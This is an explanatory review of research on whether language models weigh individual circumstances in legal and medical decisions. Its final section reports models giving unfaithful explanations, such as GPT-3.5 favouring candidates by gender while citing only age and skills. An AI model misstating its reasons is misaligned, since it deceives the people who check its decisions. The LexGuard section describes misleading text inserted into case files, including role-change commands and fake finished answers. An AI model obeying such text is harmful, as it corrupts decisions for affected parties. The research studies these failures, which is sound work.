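Sympathy seems to have influenced many of the judges, although none mentioned it in their written reasons. Their reaction may have had some legal basis. Posner and Saran accept that a judge could treat remorse as evidence that the defendant lacked the guilty mind the crime requires, though no judge gave this as a reason. The two defendants also differed in nationality, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sympathy.

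Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, GPT-4o acknowledged the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. They also told it to decide as a legal realist would, in the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent that supported conviction. It upheld the conviction every time and defended the rule with policy arguments.

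Sympathy had a clear effect only when Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had been right. They say this brought the model closer to the judges. As they describe the result, however, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

### Which state's law applies

For their second experiment, Posner and Saran used Klerman and Spamann's car accident case, in which a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota must choose between Kansas law, which caps the injured woman's damages, and Nebraska law, which does not. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the expected law in every run. The 61 federal judges who had decided the case chose that law 52 per cent of the time. Neither the judges nor any of the models clearly favoured the more sympathetic party.

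Among other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the expected law in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 per cent, o4-mini in 79 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 75 per cent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each did so in 50 per cent, about the rate that guessing would produce. GPT-4.1's errors were a clear case of flattening, not guessing, because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. It was therefore right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, where the location of the accident determines which law applies.

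The 52 per cent figure understates how well the judges did. Of the 61 judges, 48 had the South Dakota version, where the law is a flexible standard, and 46 per cent of them gave the expected answer. The other 13 had the Wyoming version, where the law is a fixed rule, and 10 of them (77 per cent) followed it. If the judges had been split evenly between the two versions, as GPT-5's runs were, their average would have been about 61 per cent. Some of the unexpected answers in the South Dakota version may also have been lawful. The state's standard takes account of where the accident happened, and, as Posner and Saran point out, some of the legal sources in the file allow a court to consider which state has the better law.

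Some judges may have departed from the expected answer to do justice. The woman had suffered severe injuries, and a court had valued her pain and similar harms at $750,000, three times the Kansas cap. The judges applied the cap 31 per cent of the time, although the expected answers required it 46 per cent. In Wyoming, both judges who avoided the cap when the rule required it openly relied on a public policy exception.

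Many other departures look like ordinary mistakes. Of the 26 judges who gave an unexpected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states. This was true by the time of the lawsuit, because the driver had moved, but the standard depends on where they lived when the accident happened. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might make fewer such mistakes in a real case.

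GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence of responsiveness. The model had to find the relevant places in a long file, combine them correctly and disregard whether the driver was a paramedic or a drug dealer. But in all eight versions, the expected answer was the one the state's legal doctrine prescribed, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-5 would recognise a case in which the right answer departs from the rule, such as one the rule's makers had not foreseen. A model could get every version right and still refuse a late benefit claim from someone whose good reason for the delay is not on the official list.

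### Formalism as a virtue and as a defect

People whom a judge dislikes have reason to prefer a formalist judge. Ridiculing a tribunal does not make someone guilty of aiding war crimes, and a driver's liability should not depend on whether the driver has a respectable job. Formalists also worry that judges who depart from the law are making their own law.

Research on bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Posner and Saran discuss, gives some support to this worry. The state's law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to return to court. An algorithm predicted that risk better than the judges did, and using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime.

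Posner and Saran lean towards seeing formalism as a defect in a judge. They argue, much as Aristotle did in his case for equity, that judges who bend a rule can prevent results that are absurd or that the public would not accept. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students, like AI, apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

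That comparison is weaker than it seems. Students are unfit to be judges for many reasons, including inexperience with trials and witnesses, but they could still be better than judges at answering a narrow legal question in an hour. The war crimes experiment does not show that the judges reached better decisions than the students, and Posner and Saran concede that there may be no objective way to tell.

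Their argument about training is more persuasive. Judges usually present their decisions as following from the law, even when something else influenced them, so a model trained on published judgments learns what Posner calls the "official story" and little about when or why good judges depart from a rule. Some of the less advanced models avoided the damages cap more often than the law allowed, as the judges did, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never did. If this trend continues, models will make fewer exceptions to the law as they get better at applying it correctly.

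Formalism mostly helps people whose circumstances the law already recognises. A formalist benefits officer would accept the tenant's discharge letter whether or not she was polite on the phone. But formalism can harm people with good reasons that the law does not mention. Human discretion, at least as these judges used it, offers them only limited help. In the war crimes case it mainly helped a man with an appealing biography, and about half of the South Dakota departures involved a misreading of where people lived.

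### Material changes in Chinese criminal cases

Posner and Saran changed a few details in two cases. Chen, Cai and colleagues made many kinds of changes to Chinese criminal cases and asked GPT-5.2 which articles of the Criminal Law applied. A material change might add an intermediary to a bribery case, raise the amount of money involved or have the defendant surrender to the police. They also tested LexGuard, a system they built around GPT-5.2 that checks the model's proposals against formal versions of the statutes.

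| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change alignment, after material changes | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Exactly the right articles, after material changes | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Invariance, after misleading text | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Correct answers that misleading text made wrong | 0.56 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 handled most material changes well, but in about three cases in ten it missed at least one article or added one that did not apply. The change alignment score of 0.74 is harder to interpret than the score for naming exactly the right articles, because the paper's main text defines change alignment as the share of decisions that change, while the appendix describes it as an average score on material changes.

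GPT-5.2's very low invariance score of 0.06 comes from a test in which Chen, Cai and colleagues added text designed to mislead the model, rather than ordinary immaterial details such as a paraphrase or a defendant's wealth. Some of the text cited invented legal authority or demanded a particular verdict, while other passages told the model to adopt a new role or imitated the format of a finished answer. A model that ignores a defendant's nationality could still be misled by such passages, so the score is weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 would treat ordinary irrelevant facts. It is more relevant to a court or benefits office where the parties can put their own text into the file.

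The scoring was also strict, since adding or dropping a single article counted as a change and the real cases in this test involve four or five articles on average. It is hard to say how much of the instability the misleading text caused without knowing how often the list of articles changes when the model sees the same case again. The figure for correct answers that became wrong is also uncertain because it is based on very few answers. LexGuard was right in only about 5 to 11 per cent of these cases before the misleading text was added.

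The researchers measured change alignment on short invented cases and invariance on longer real ones, so the two main scores do not show that GPT-5.2 is better at changing its answers than at keeping them.

### A solver that checks the conditions

LexGuard divides the work between language models, which read the case, and a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It works in four steps:

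1. Language models help translate the statutes into formal conditions, covering matters such as the act, the person's intent, the amount involved and any exceptions. The researchers then check these conditions on known cases.
2. Two copies of the model, one acting for the prosecution and one for the defence, list the facts of the new case and propose articles that might apply.
3. The solver compares the facts with the conditions for each proposed article and rejects any article whose conditions are not met.
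4. If the two sides' facts or proposals conflict, the system returns to the case to resolve the conflict.

In one example, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. The solver starts with the most severe penalty range and works down. The amount is too small for the two highest ranges, and the case has no serious circumstances to justify the next one, so the maximum is three years in prison.

The solver seems to account for much of LexGuard's accuracy. On a collection of real cases, LexGuard scored 79 out of 100 for identifying the articles that define specific offences, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added articles. Without the solver it scored 61, worse than the 70 GPT-5.2 achieved alone. LexGuard was also much better than GPT-5.2 at telling similar offences apart. When at least one of a group of easily confused articles applied, LexGuard chose exactly the right ones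 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2. A case took less than two minutes on average and cost about eight cents.

Misleading text still changed LexGuard's answer about three times in four. It also did poorly on cases that changed a defendant's state of mind or role in the crime, which are often the details that matter most to how blameworthy someone is. It scored 51 per cent on the specific offences in those cases, though there were only 24 such cases.

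The solver also depends on the facts that the language models give it, and in the methamphetamine example some of these did not match the case file as printed in the paper. The file states that the police arrested the man and that he had earlier spent time in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. The language models recorded that he had turned himself in and had earlier convictions. The solver reasoned correctly from these mistaken facts that he deserved a heavier punishment as a repeat offender and might deserve a lighter one for surrendering.

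Even with accurate facts, the solver can use only those its conditions cover. This screens out a defendant's wealth, but it also brings back Meehl's broken-leg problem, because an unusual hardship cannot affect the result if nobody wrote a condition for it. Chen, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard does not yet handle open-ended legal standards. "Good cause" for returning a form late is one of these, so the tenant's office could use such a solver to check the dates of her hospital stay but not to decide what counts as good cause.

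### Details that should not affect a sentence

Sentence lengths, measured in months, can reveal biases too small to change a judge's choice between two states' laws. Hu and colleagues created 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese judgments by changing 65 kinds of detail that should not matter, from the defendant's wealth to the judge's age. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, changing such a detail altered the models' sentences in roughly one case in six.

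Some of this was probably noise, so the researchers also checked whether each detail pushed sentences consistently in one direction. A statistical test with a 10 per cent threshold will find an effect about one time in ten even when there is none. Hu and colleagues therefore asked whether each model had more significant effects than chance would produce. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at that setting did.

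The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Models generally gave women shorter sentences where gender made a difference, and tended to give rural defendants longer ones where household registration did. Earlier studies had found both patterns in human decisions. The level of the court was among the details that most often affected sentences, perhaps because higher courts usually hear more serious cases and the models had learned to associate those courts with severe punishment.

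Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased, which suggests that they had learned the courts' prejudices along with their decisions. On average, the models' sentences still differed from the real ones by more than five years.

These findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which sympathy did not affect the decisions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One reason may be the task, since legal doctrine can settle which state's law applies but rarely dictates the exact length of a sentence in months. The models also differed, as Hu and colleagues mostly tested small and mid-sized models that do not reason at length before answering. However, they did not find newer models less biased than older ones, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek was not clearly fairer than the rest, so more advanced models may still be biased.

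The study covers only details that should make no difference to the outcome, so it cannot show whether a model reduces a sentence by the right amount when a defendant has two mitigating circumstances instead of one.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for two biases that psychologists have found in people. In the halo effect, one impressive trait influences unrelated judgments. In the virtuous victim effect, being harmed by another person makes someone seem more moral. Liu gave each model pairs of short invented cases and averaged about ten answers to each version.

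In a case about discrimination at work, all five models awarded 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation when the employer was prestigious, compared with 3 times as much in research on human decisions. For stealing from patients, DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor to about a year more than a receptionist, while three other models gave the two similar sentences and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. All five models rated a student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale after a classmate broke her iPad. People rated it 0.5 points higher.

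Liu also reports that the models did not give a victim of sexual assault a lower score for having at first consented to intimacy. But only two models rated both versions of this story, and both gave the victim the highest possible score each time, which left little room for a difference to show.

These results are tentative. Ten answers are too few when they vary this much. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Some of the details may also be legally relevant. Employees of a prestigious firm might have lost higher salaries, and a court could reasonably find that a doctor who steals from patients has abused a position of trust.

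### Cases told without a lawyer

In most of these tests, a lawyer, a judge or a researcher had already selected and organised the facts. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such tests measure models' best performance, and that performance may be worst for people without lawyers. At least one side had no lawyer in 27 per cent of US federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019 and in about three-quarters of civil cases in state courts. In New York in 2013, 98 per cent of tenants in eviction cases had no lawyer.

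Chief judges and court clerks surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, reported that submissions from people without lawyers were often hard to read, left out important information and buried the main facts in a long story. Language models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, and they often fail to ask about missing facts.

Lou and Shin cite research in which models that were missing information silently assumed something and answered 41.1 per cent of the time. They also cite evidence that training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. Progress on legal exams could therefore help people whose lawyers know which facts to include, while doing little for people without lawyers or even making models less reliable for them.

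To illustrate the problem, Lou and Shin took multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a test based on law school exams, and altered them in two ways that resemble the writing of people without lawyers. Three models did worse on the altered questions. This supports their concern, but answering an exam question differs from deciding someone's case, and the altered questions were probably still clearer than most claimants' letters.

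In an experiment that Lou and Shin describe, members of the public and lawyers wrote legal claims based on the same facts, and retired judges rated the claims without knowing who had written them. The lay writers were worse at reporting the details that mattered legally, and the judges generally gave their claims lower ratings. Researchers could test a model more realistically by giving it both sets of claims and comparing its decisions. The benefits office could do the same with tenants' own letters and a welfare adviser's versions of them.

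## Doctors and language models on patients' circumstances

Patients, like people who go to court without a lawyer, often don't know which facts about their lives matter to a decision. Suppose a man's diabetes is getting worse because his memory is failing and he forgets his tablets. A doctor who doesn't find this out may prescribe a stronger drug, which follows the textbook but won't help him if he forgets to take it. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, call this a contextual error, meaning a care plan that is inappropriate because it overlooks relevant circumstances in the patient's life. These include money, work, caring duties, emotional state and help from family or friends.

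A patient's preferences are distinct from their circumstances, but doctors can confuse the two. For *On paper it was a surgical success*, Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 hospital specialists in the Netherlands, who all considered context important. But 11 of the 45 cases the specialists described concerned what a patient wanted, such as a woman's refusal to be resuscitated, rather than circumstances that affected the patient's care.

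### Actors posing as patients

Weiner, Schwartz and others tested how doctors handle such circumstances by sending actors to 111 US internists, who did not know which patients were actors. *Uncharted territory*, by Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues, describes the design. The actors made 399 visits and played four cases, each in versions with and without complications that a doctor could overlook. In one case, the patient had worsening asthma. The medical complication was acid reflux, and the complication in the patient's life was that he or she could not afford the inhaler. Some versions had both complications and some had neither.

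The doctors made an error-free plan in 73 per cent of visits without a complication, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2011), a summary on a US government patient-safety website. The figure fell to 22 per cent when the patient's circumstances were the complication, and to 9 per cent when there was also a medical complication. The doctors also followed up fewer clues about circumstances than about medical complications.

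The experiment resembles a paired-case test, except that the doctors had to ask for the detail that had changed. People who avoid medical AI because they expect a doctor to notice what is different about them may expect too much of doctors. The 22 per cent success rate does not apply to ordinary visits, because the researchers chose cases in which overlooking the patient's circumstances would spoil the plan. Weiner estimates that contextual errors occur in about 15 per cent of medical encounters.

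Schwartz and colleagues also calculated the cost of treatment that doctors wrongly gave or left out. Medical and contextual errors together cost about $174,000, or about $436 a visit. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) reports a median excess cost of $231 a visit when doctors overlooked clues about patients' circumstances. Much of the excess came from unnecessary medicines, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Uncharted territory* (2012).

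Only $8,745 of the $174,000, about 5 per cent, was apparent from the medical records. Suppose a patient can't afford their insulin and doesn't tell the doctor. If the doctor raises the dose, the record will show a reasonable response to poorly controlled diabetes and won't mention money. A language model given this record would have no way to distinguish the case from an ordinary one. Records can also describe things that never happened. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues also used actors in the later study, and found that 18 per cent of the time, doctors and nurses who had not yet received feedback recorded tasks they hadn't performed.

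Schwartz and Weiner, whose group ran the main studies of real visits, own a company that uses these methods to advise healthcare providers. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

### Recordings of real visits

In the 2013 study, patients at two clinics for US military veterans carried hidden recorders into visits with 139 trainee doctors. Weiner and colleagues found 548 red flags, their term for clues that something in a patient's life is interfering with care. The trainees asked about 32 per cent of the flags overall, 44 per cent of those for poorly controlled diabetes but only 17 per cent of those for missed appointments. In 208 cases the trainee asked about a relevant circumstance or the patient volunteered it, and the trainees adapted the care plan in 59 per cent of these cases.

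This figure measures something different from the 22 per cent in the actor study, though it looks far better. The actors' circumstances were in the script, so the researchers knew when a doctor had missed one, whereas a circumstance in the recordings could count as missed only if someone mentioned it.

For *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (2020), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues later collected 4,496 recordings of 666 clinicians at six veterans' medical centres. One patient's blood sugar had risen sharply. The doctor asked why, learned that the patient's medicines had twice been stolen from the entrance to an apartment, and had them sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead. Four months later, the patient's blood sugar had nearly returned to its earlier level. After clinicians started receiving examples like this from their own clinics, the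 share of known circumstances they took into account rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

Patients did better when the plan took account of their circumstances. The problem behind the red flag improved in 71 per cent of these cases in the first study and 73 per cent in the second, compared with 46 per cent of the other cases in both studies. The people judging the outcomes did not know which plans took account of patients' circumstances. But neither study assigned the plans at random, and doctors may find it easiest to adapt a plan when the problem is easy to solve.

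Weiner and colleagues estimate that the feedback programme, which cost about $337,000, saved $25.2 million by preventing 987 hospital stays. These savings are much less certain than the improvement in care plans, because the effect seems large for a five-point improvement and emergency visits did not fall.

### Software that points out circumstances

A computer can remind a doctor about a patient's circumstances without making any decision. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of such reminders with 39 clinicians in Chicago. Before each of 452 visits, the patient answered questions about difficulties such as trouble taking medicines or getting to appointments. In 177 visits chosen at random, software displayed the answers in the clinician's notes, along with warning signs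 from the patient's record, and sometimes issued an alert.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician asked about a red flag | 50% | 59% |
| Plan took account of a known circumstance | 50% | 58% |
| Problem had improved about six months later | 49% | 43% |

The software improved the care plans but not the patients' health. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The main analysis was also poorly suited to finding a benefit, because it adjusted for whether the plan took account of the circumstance, and getting plans to do so was the main way the software could have helped.

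Even an effective reminder might not have produced a detectable benefit. If adapting a plan raises a patient's chance of improving by about 25 percentage points, as the recordings suggest, then adapting an additional 8 per cent of plans would raise the overall rate of improvement by only about two points, which a trial of this size could not detect. Clinicians using the software still failed to act on more than four in ten known circumstances, so a decision aid can identify a relevant fact without clinicians acting on it.

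### Models answering patients' questions

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models on 2,756 real cases from online medical forums in English and Chinese. Each case came from a discussion that included a reply from a verified doctor. Language models extracted the patient's story, the question and the doctor's advice from each discussion, then checked the advice against medical evidence. The researchers discarded cases in which any of the advice contradicted the evidence.

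Another model turned the doctor's advice into a list of criteria, about six per case, each with a weight from −10 to 10. A response earns

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

with results below zero counted as zero. Suppose a case has criteria worth 8 points for naming the likely cause and 6 for recommending a blood test, and a penalty of 10 for suggesting a dangerous drug. A response that does all three scores 4/14, or 0.29.

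GPT-5.2 had the highest average, 39.2 per cent. Its error rate on criteria for context awareness was 48 per cent, while the other five models compared had rates of 56 to 65 per cent. Context awareness covers responding to a patient's history, location and stated constraints, and asking for clarification when needed. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on completeness and communication, with error rates of about 50 per cent on each, and better on accuracy, with 38 per cent.

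Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of failure in each leading model's 100 worst cases. Neglect of context accounted for 35 to 48 per cent of these failures and overgeneralised guidelines for 22 to 32 per cent, while invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for at most about 8 per cent. The paper's summary applies the 35 to 48 per cent range to failures in general, but the worst 100 cases may not be typical. Neglect of context is also a much broader category than Weiner's contextual errors, since it includes ignoring test results or medical history.

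Elsewhere Yan and colleagues attribute failures to gaps in knowledge, because all six models did better on recent cases when they could look up medical sources. This explanation fits the small model Qwen3-14B, whose score rose from 8.7 to 15.5 per cent, but hardly fits GPT-5.2, whose score rose only from 36.8 to 37.2 per cent. Better access to medical facts would probably do little to improve how the best models use context.

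A score of 39 per cent may understate the quality of a model's advice, because the criteria come from doctors' replies and a model can lose points for advice that is different but equally good. The criteria also omit any of a patient's circumstances that the doctor on the forum overlooked. The automatic scores correlated only moderately (0.54) with those of two doctors who checked 50 cases.

Newer models do well on a related test. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios based on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. The right treatment in a scenario can depend on the severity of the illness, the patient's other conditions or how earlier treatment went. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the recommendations in 83.1 per cent of scenarios without looking anything up, compared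 with 71.6 per cent for the older and smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Fewer than 1 per cent of any model's plans contained a major error.

These results suggest that recent models can adapt care to many medical differences between patients. But the scenarios test only differences that the reference work covers, and a diabetes guideline is unlikely to cover patients whose medicines are stolen.

### When one finding changes the diagnosis

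Flattening is easiest to see when a patient closely resembles a familiar case but has one finding that points to a different diagnosis. Psychologists use the term "Einstellung effect" for the habit of sticking with a familiar solution when it no longer fits. Kim and colleagues (2025) reported that language models show this effect in clinical problems. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases.

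The researchers began with patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely, and had a language model rewrite each patient's data as a first-person story. A model then replaced the findings that favoured the first disease with findings that favoured the second and left the rest of the story unchanged. The main score, the bias trap rate, is the share of altered cases in which a model repeats the original diagnosis. It counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly.

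| Model | Original case correct | Altered case: correct | Altered case: original diagnosis repeated | Altered case: another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

(The last three columns include only pairs whose original case the model got right. Those for correct and other wrong diagnoses follow from the paper's published rates.)

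GPT-5 changed its diagnosis in about half of these pairs, but only about 60 per cent of its new diagnoses were right, so the rate of change alone would overstate how well it responded. Models were especially likely to miss diseases such as a blood clot in the lung or a new HIV infection, which can resemble common conditions like anxiety or flu.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its resistance to the trap, and among the general models they tested, GPT-5 most often got both cases in a pair right. These results give little support to their conclusion that larger models develop stronger expectations and become more likely to overlook evidence against them.

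The test is also unusually hard. The original cases were close calls, which may be why even GPT-5 got nearly half of them wrong. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96 per cent, but they judged suggested diagnoses rather than making their own, so the results do not show whether doctors would make the same mistake. All three models in the table date from 2025, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

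Chen, Zhu and colleagues also built a system that makes a model check the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and look for expected findings that are missing. The system raised the share of pairs with both diagnoses right from 12 to 24 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. Much of this gain came from the model diagnosing more of the original cases correctly. Among pairs whose original case it diagnosed correctly, the share whose altered case it also diagnosed correctly rose only from 29 to 35 per cent.

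### The way a patient writes

A model can also react to details that should make no difference, such as how anxiously a patient writes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten doctors with five models on three yes-or-no decisions: whether a patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the message in a more colourful or uncertain tone. No doctor saw two versions of the same case.

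On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5 per cent). But when the messages were rewritten in a more colourful tone, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewriting the messages often made this worse.

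Rewriting a message might accidentally change the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the majority of doctors gave the same answer before and after the rewrite. Averaged over all four kinds of change, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for MedGemma-27B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

The doctors were stable in this second analysis partly because the researchers selected cases on which most doctors had not changed their minds. The models' losses are more informative, but some might come from rewriting in general rather than from tone or gender, because there was no plain paraphrase for comparison. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had already reported that models changed treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when gender or style changed. Both studies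 used models that are now old.

GPT-5.4, a more recent model, still had trouble ignoring misleading text. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The model chose that answer 21 per cent of the time when the sentence gave invented medical evidence, and 49 per cent when it simply asserted that the answer was correct.

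An assertion from an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often, but one from the patient made it do so only 4 points more often. It is sensible to doubt a patient's opinion about an exam question. It would be a serious fault if models also doubted a patient who said that a doctor's note was mistaken or that the prescribed drug was too expensive. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not test whether they do.

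### Whether models ask

Most of these tests give the model all the facts at once. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases in which they had to request information one item at a time. Each case had three rounds, from the patient's first visit to long-term treatment, and the models gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan in every round.

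Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, at 68.1 per cent, and the average was 56.3 per cent. Models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the last, when they often asked for just one or two items. They did not read genetic results that were critical for choosing a treatment.

Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Asking more questions might have raised scores, but more capable models may be better at both asking and diagnosing. The format probably lowered the totals somewhat, since about a third of requests were invalid or were for results not yet available.

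Braitsch and colleagues compare the models to novice doctors, who also tend to stop looking once they have found a plausible explanation. That comparison relies on earlier research about doctors, not on doctors working through the same 20 cases. The missing information was mostly clinical, such as laboratory results, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model would ask how a patient gets to the hospital or who looks after her children.

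LiveMedBench comes closer to this, because some of its cases test whether a model asks for important missing details before giving advice. Yan and colleagues report that even the best models often failed to ask. But these cases make up only 4.5 per cent of the collection, and a model that answers a single forum post cannot use the patient's reply.

### Doctors and models on the same cases

Gourabathina and colleagues gave doctors and models the same cases, changing only details that should not affect the advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues used scenarios where the details should matter. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 of these scenarios, with one doctor per scenario. They then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their plans.

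| Setting | Doctor alone | After seeing the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care | 30% | 60% |
| All 200 scenarios | 50.5% | 70.0% |

The figures measure how often the plans followed the reference work's recommendations. The doctors' low scores mostly reflect omitted steps rather than dangerous choices, and more than half the scenarios fell outside their usual work. Doctors also write short notes and may postpone a test until a later visit. Some of the improvement could have come from looking at the case a second time, since no group revised its plans without AI. Still, revisions made the plan worse in only 3 per cent of scenarios, so the advice was useful on balance.

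Following a guideline closely can also produce a plan that a patient cannot carry out. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a study in ordinary clinics in which doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. The doctors may have done better partly because they knew what their patients could afford or manage.

None of these experiments compares how well doctors and models discover a patient's circumstances. The actor visits and recordings tested only doctors, while LiveMedBench, MedEinst and the blood-cancer cases tested only models. The doctors' 22 per cent and GPT-5.2's 39 per cent are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of error-free plans and the second is an average of points earned.

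Researchers could use the actors' cases to compare models with doctors directly. A simulated patient would tell the model that her asthma was getting worse and hint about money, but she would reveal that she could not afford her inhaler only if the model asked. Researchers would run all four versions of the case and record separately whether the model asked and whether its plan used the answer. They would need unpublished scripts, and a new group of doctors because the original visits took place more than 15 years ago. The doctors should also meet some of the patients by text, since a face-to-face visit offers clues that text messages do not.

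## Whether a model's stated reasons show what moved its decision

A care plan can mention that a patient can't afford her inhaler and still be the plan a model would have written for anyone with asthma. In the tenant's refusal letter, a sentence about her hospital stay would probably make the refusal seem fairer, as individualised reasons did in the German experiment, but it would be weak evidence that the stay affected the decision. The stay is in the file and official letters often mention the claimant's circumstances, so a language model is likely to include such a sentence either way.

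Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation identifies what actually caused the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still be correct or convincing. Suppose a model refuses the tenant's claim because her letter is badly spelled, but gives lateness as the reason. Lateness is a lawful ground for refusal, so an officer who checks the decision against the rules will find nothing wrong.

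### Removing the reason

The basic test of an explanation's faithfulness is a paired-case test. Testers remove or alter a detail that the explanation names, run the case again and see whether the decision changes. They can also alter a detail that the explanation leaves out.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

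*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a test of whether models' stated reasons determined their decisions. Models judged whether patients were eligible for clinical trials and gave reasons for each rejection. The researchers then edited the patients' records so that those reasons no longer applied. GPT-5 reversed its decision in 59.5 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65 per cent, so each model still rejected more than a third of these patients. Some of them may have had another disqualifying condition that the model noticed but did not list. A second model checked the edited records for contradictions but may have missed some.

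If a model says it rejected a candidate because something was missing, testers can supply it and see whether the decision changes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a model that passed over a film, citing a detail missing from its profile. When the researchers added a sentence with such a detail, the model switched to that film and gave the new sentence as its reason. The sentence was false, but this didn't affect the test because the model's claim was only about what the profile contained.

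Removing one detail can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when a decision has several independent reasons, no single one is necessary. If the tenant had returned her form late without good cause and had also moved out, either fact alone would end her benefit. Removing only one would not change the decision, so testers have to remove both at once.

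### Comparing what is cited with what matters

Matton and colleagues extended the test to every important detail in a question. They gave each detail, which they call a concept, two scores. The first is its effect on the answer:

effect of C = average of D(P(answers | C changed), P(answers | original))

Here P is the distribution of answers over many runs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers the different ways of changing C. The second score is how often the model's explanations imply that C mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the details in a question, so a model scores close to 1 if it cites influential details often and unimportant ones rarely.

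In one medical exam question, a 19-year-old has collapsed at cheerleading practice. She insists that she is fat and refuses intravenous fluid and meals, and the model has to choose a long-term treatment. These are the scores for three of the details with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Detail | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
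| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The most influential detail in the question never appeared in the explanations. A doctor reading them would have thought the choice was based on the patient's blood pressure and pulse.

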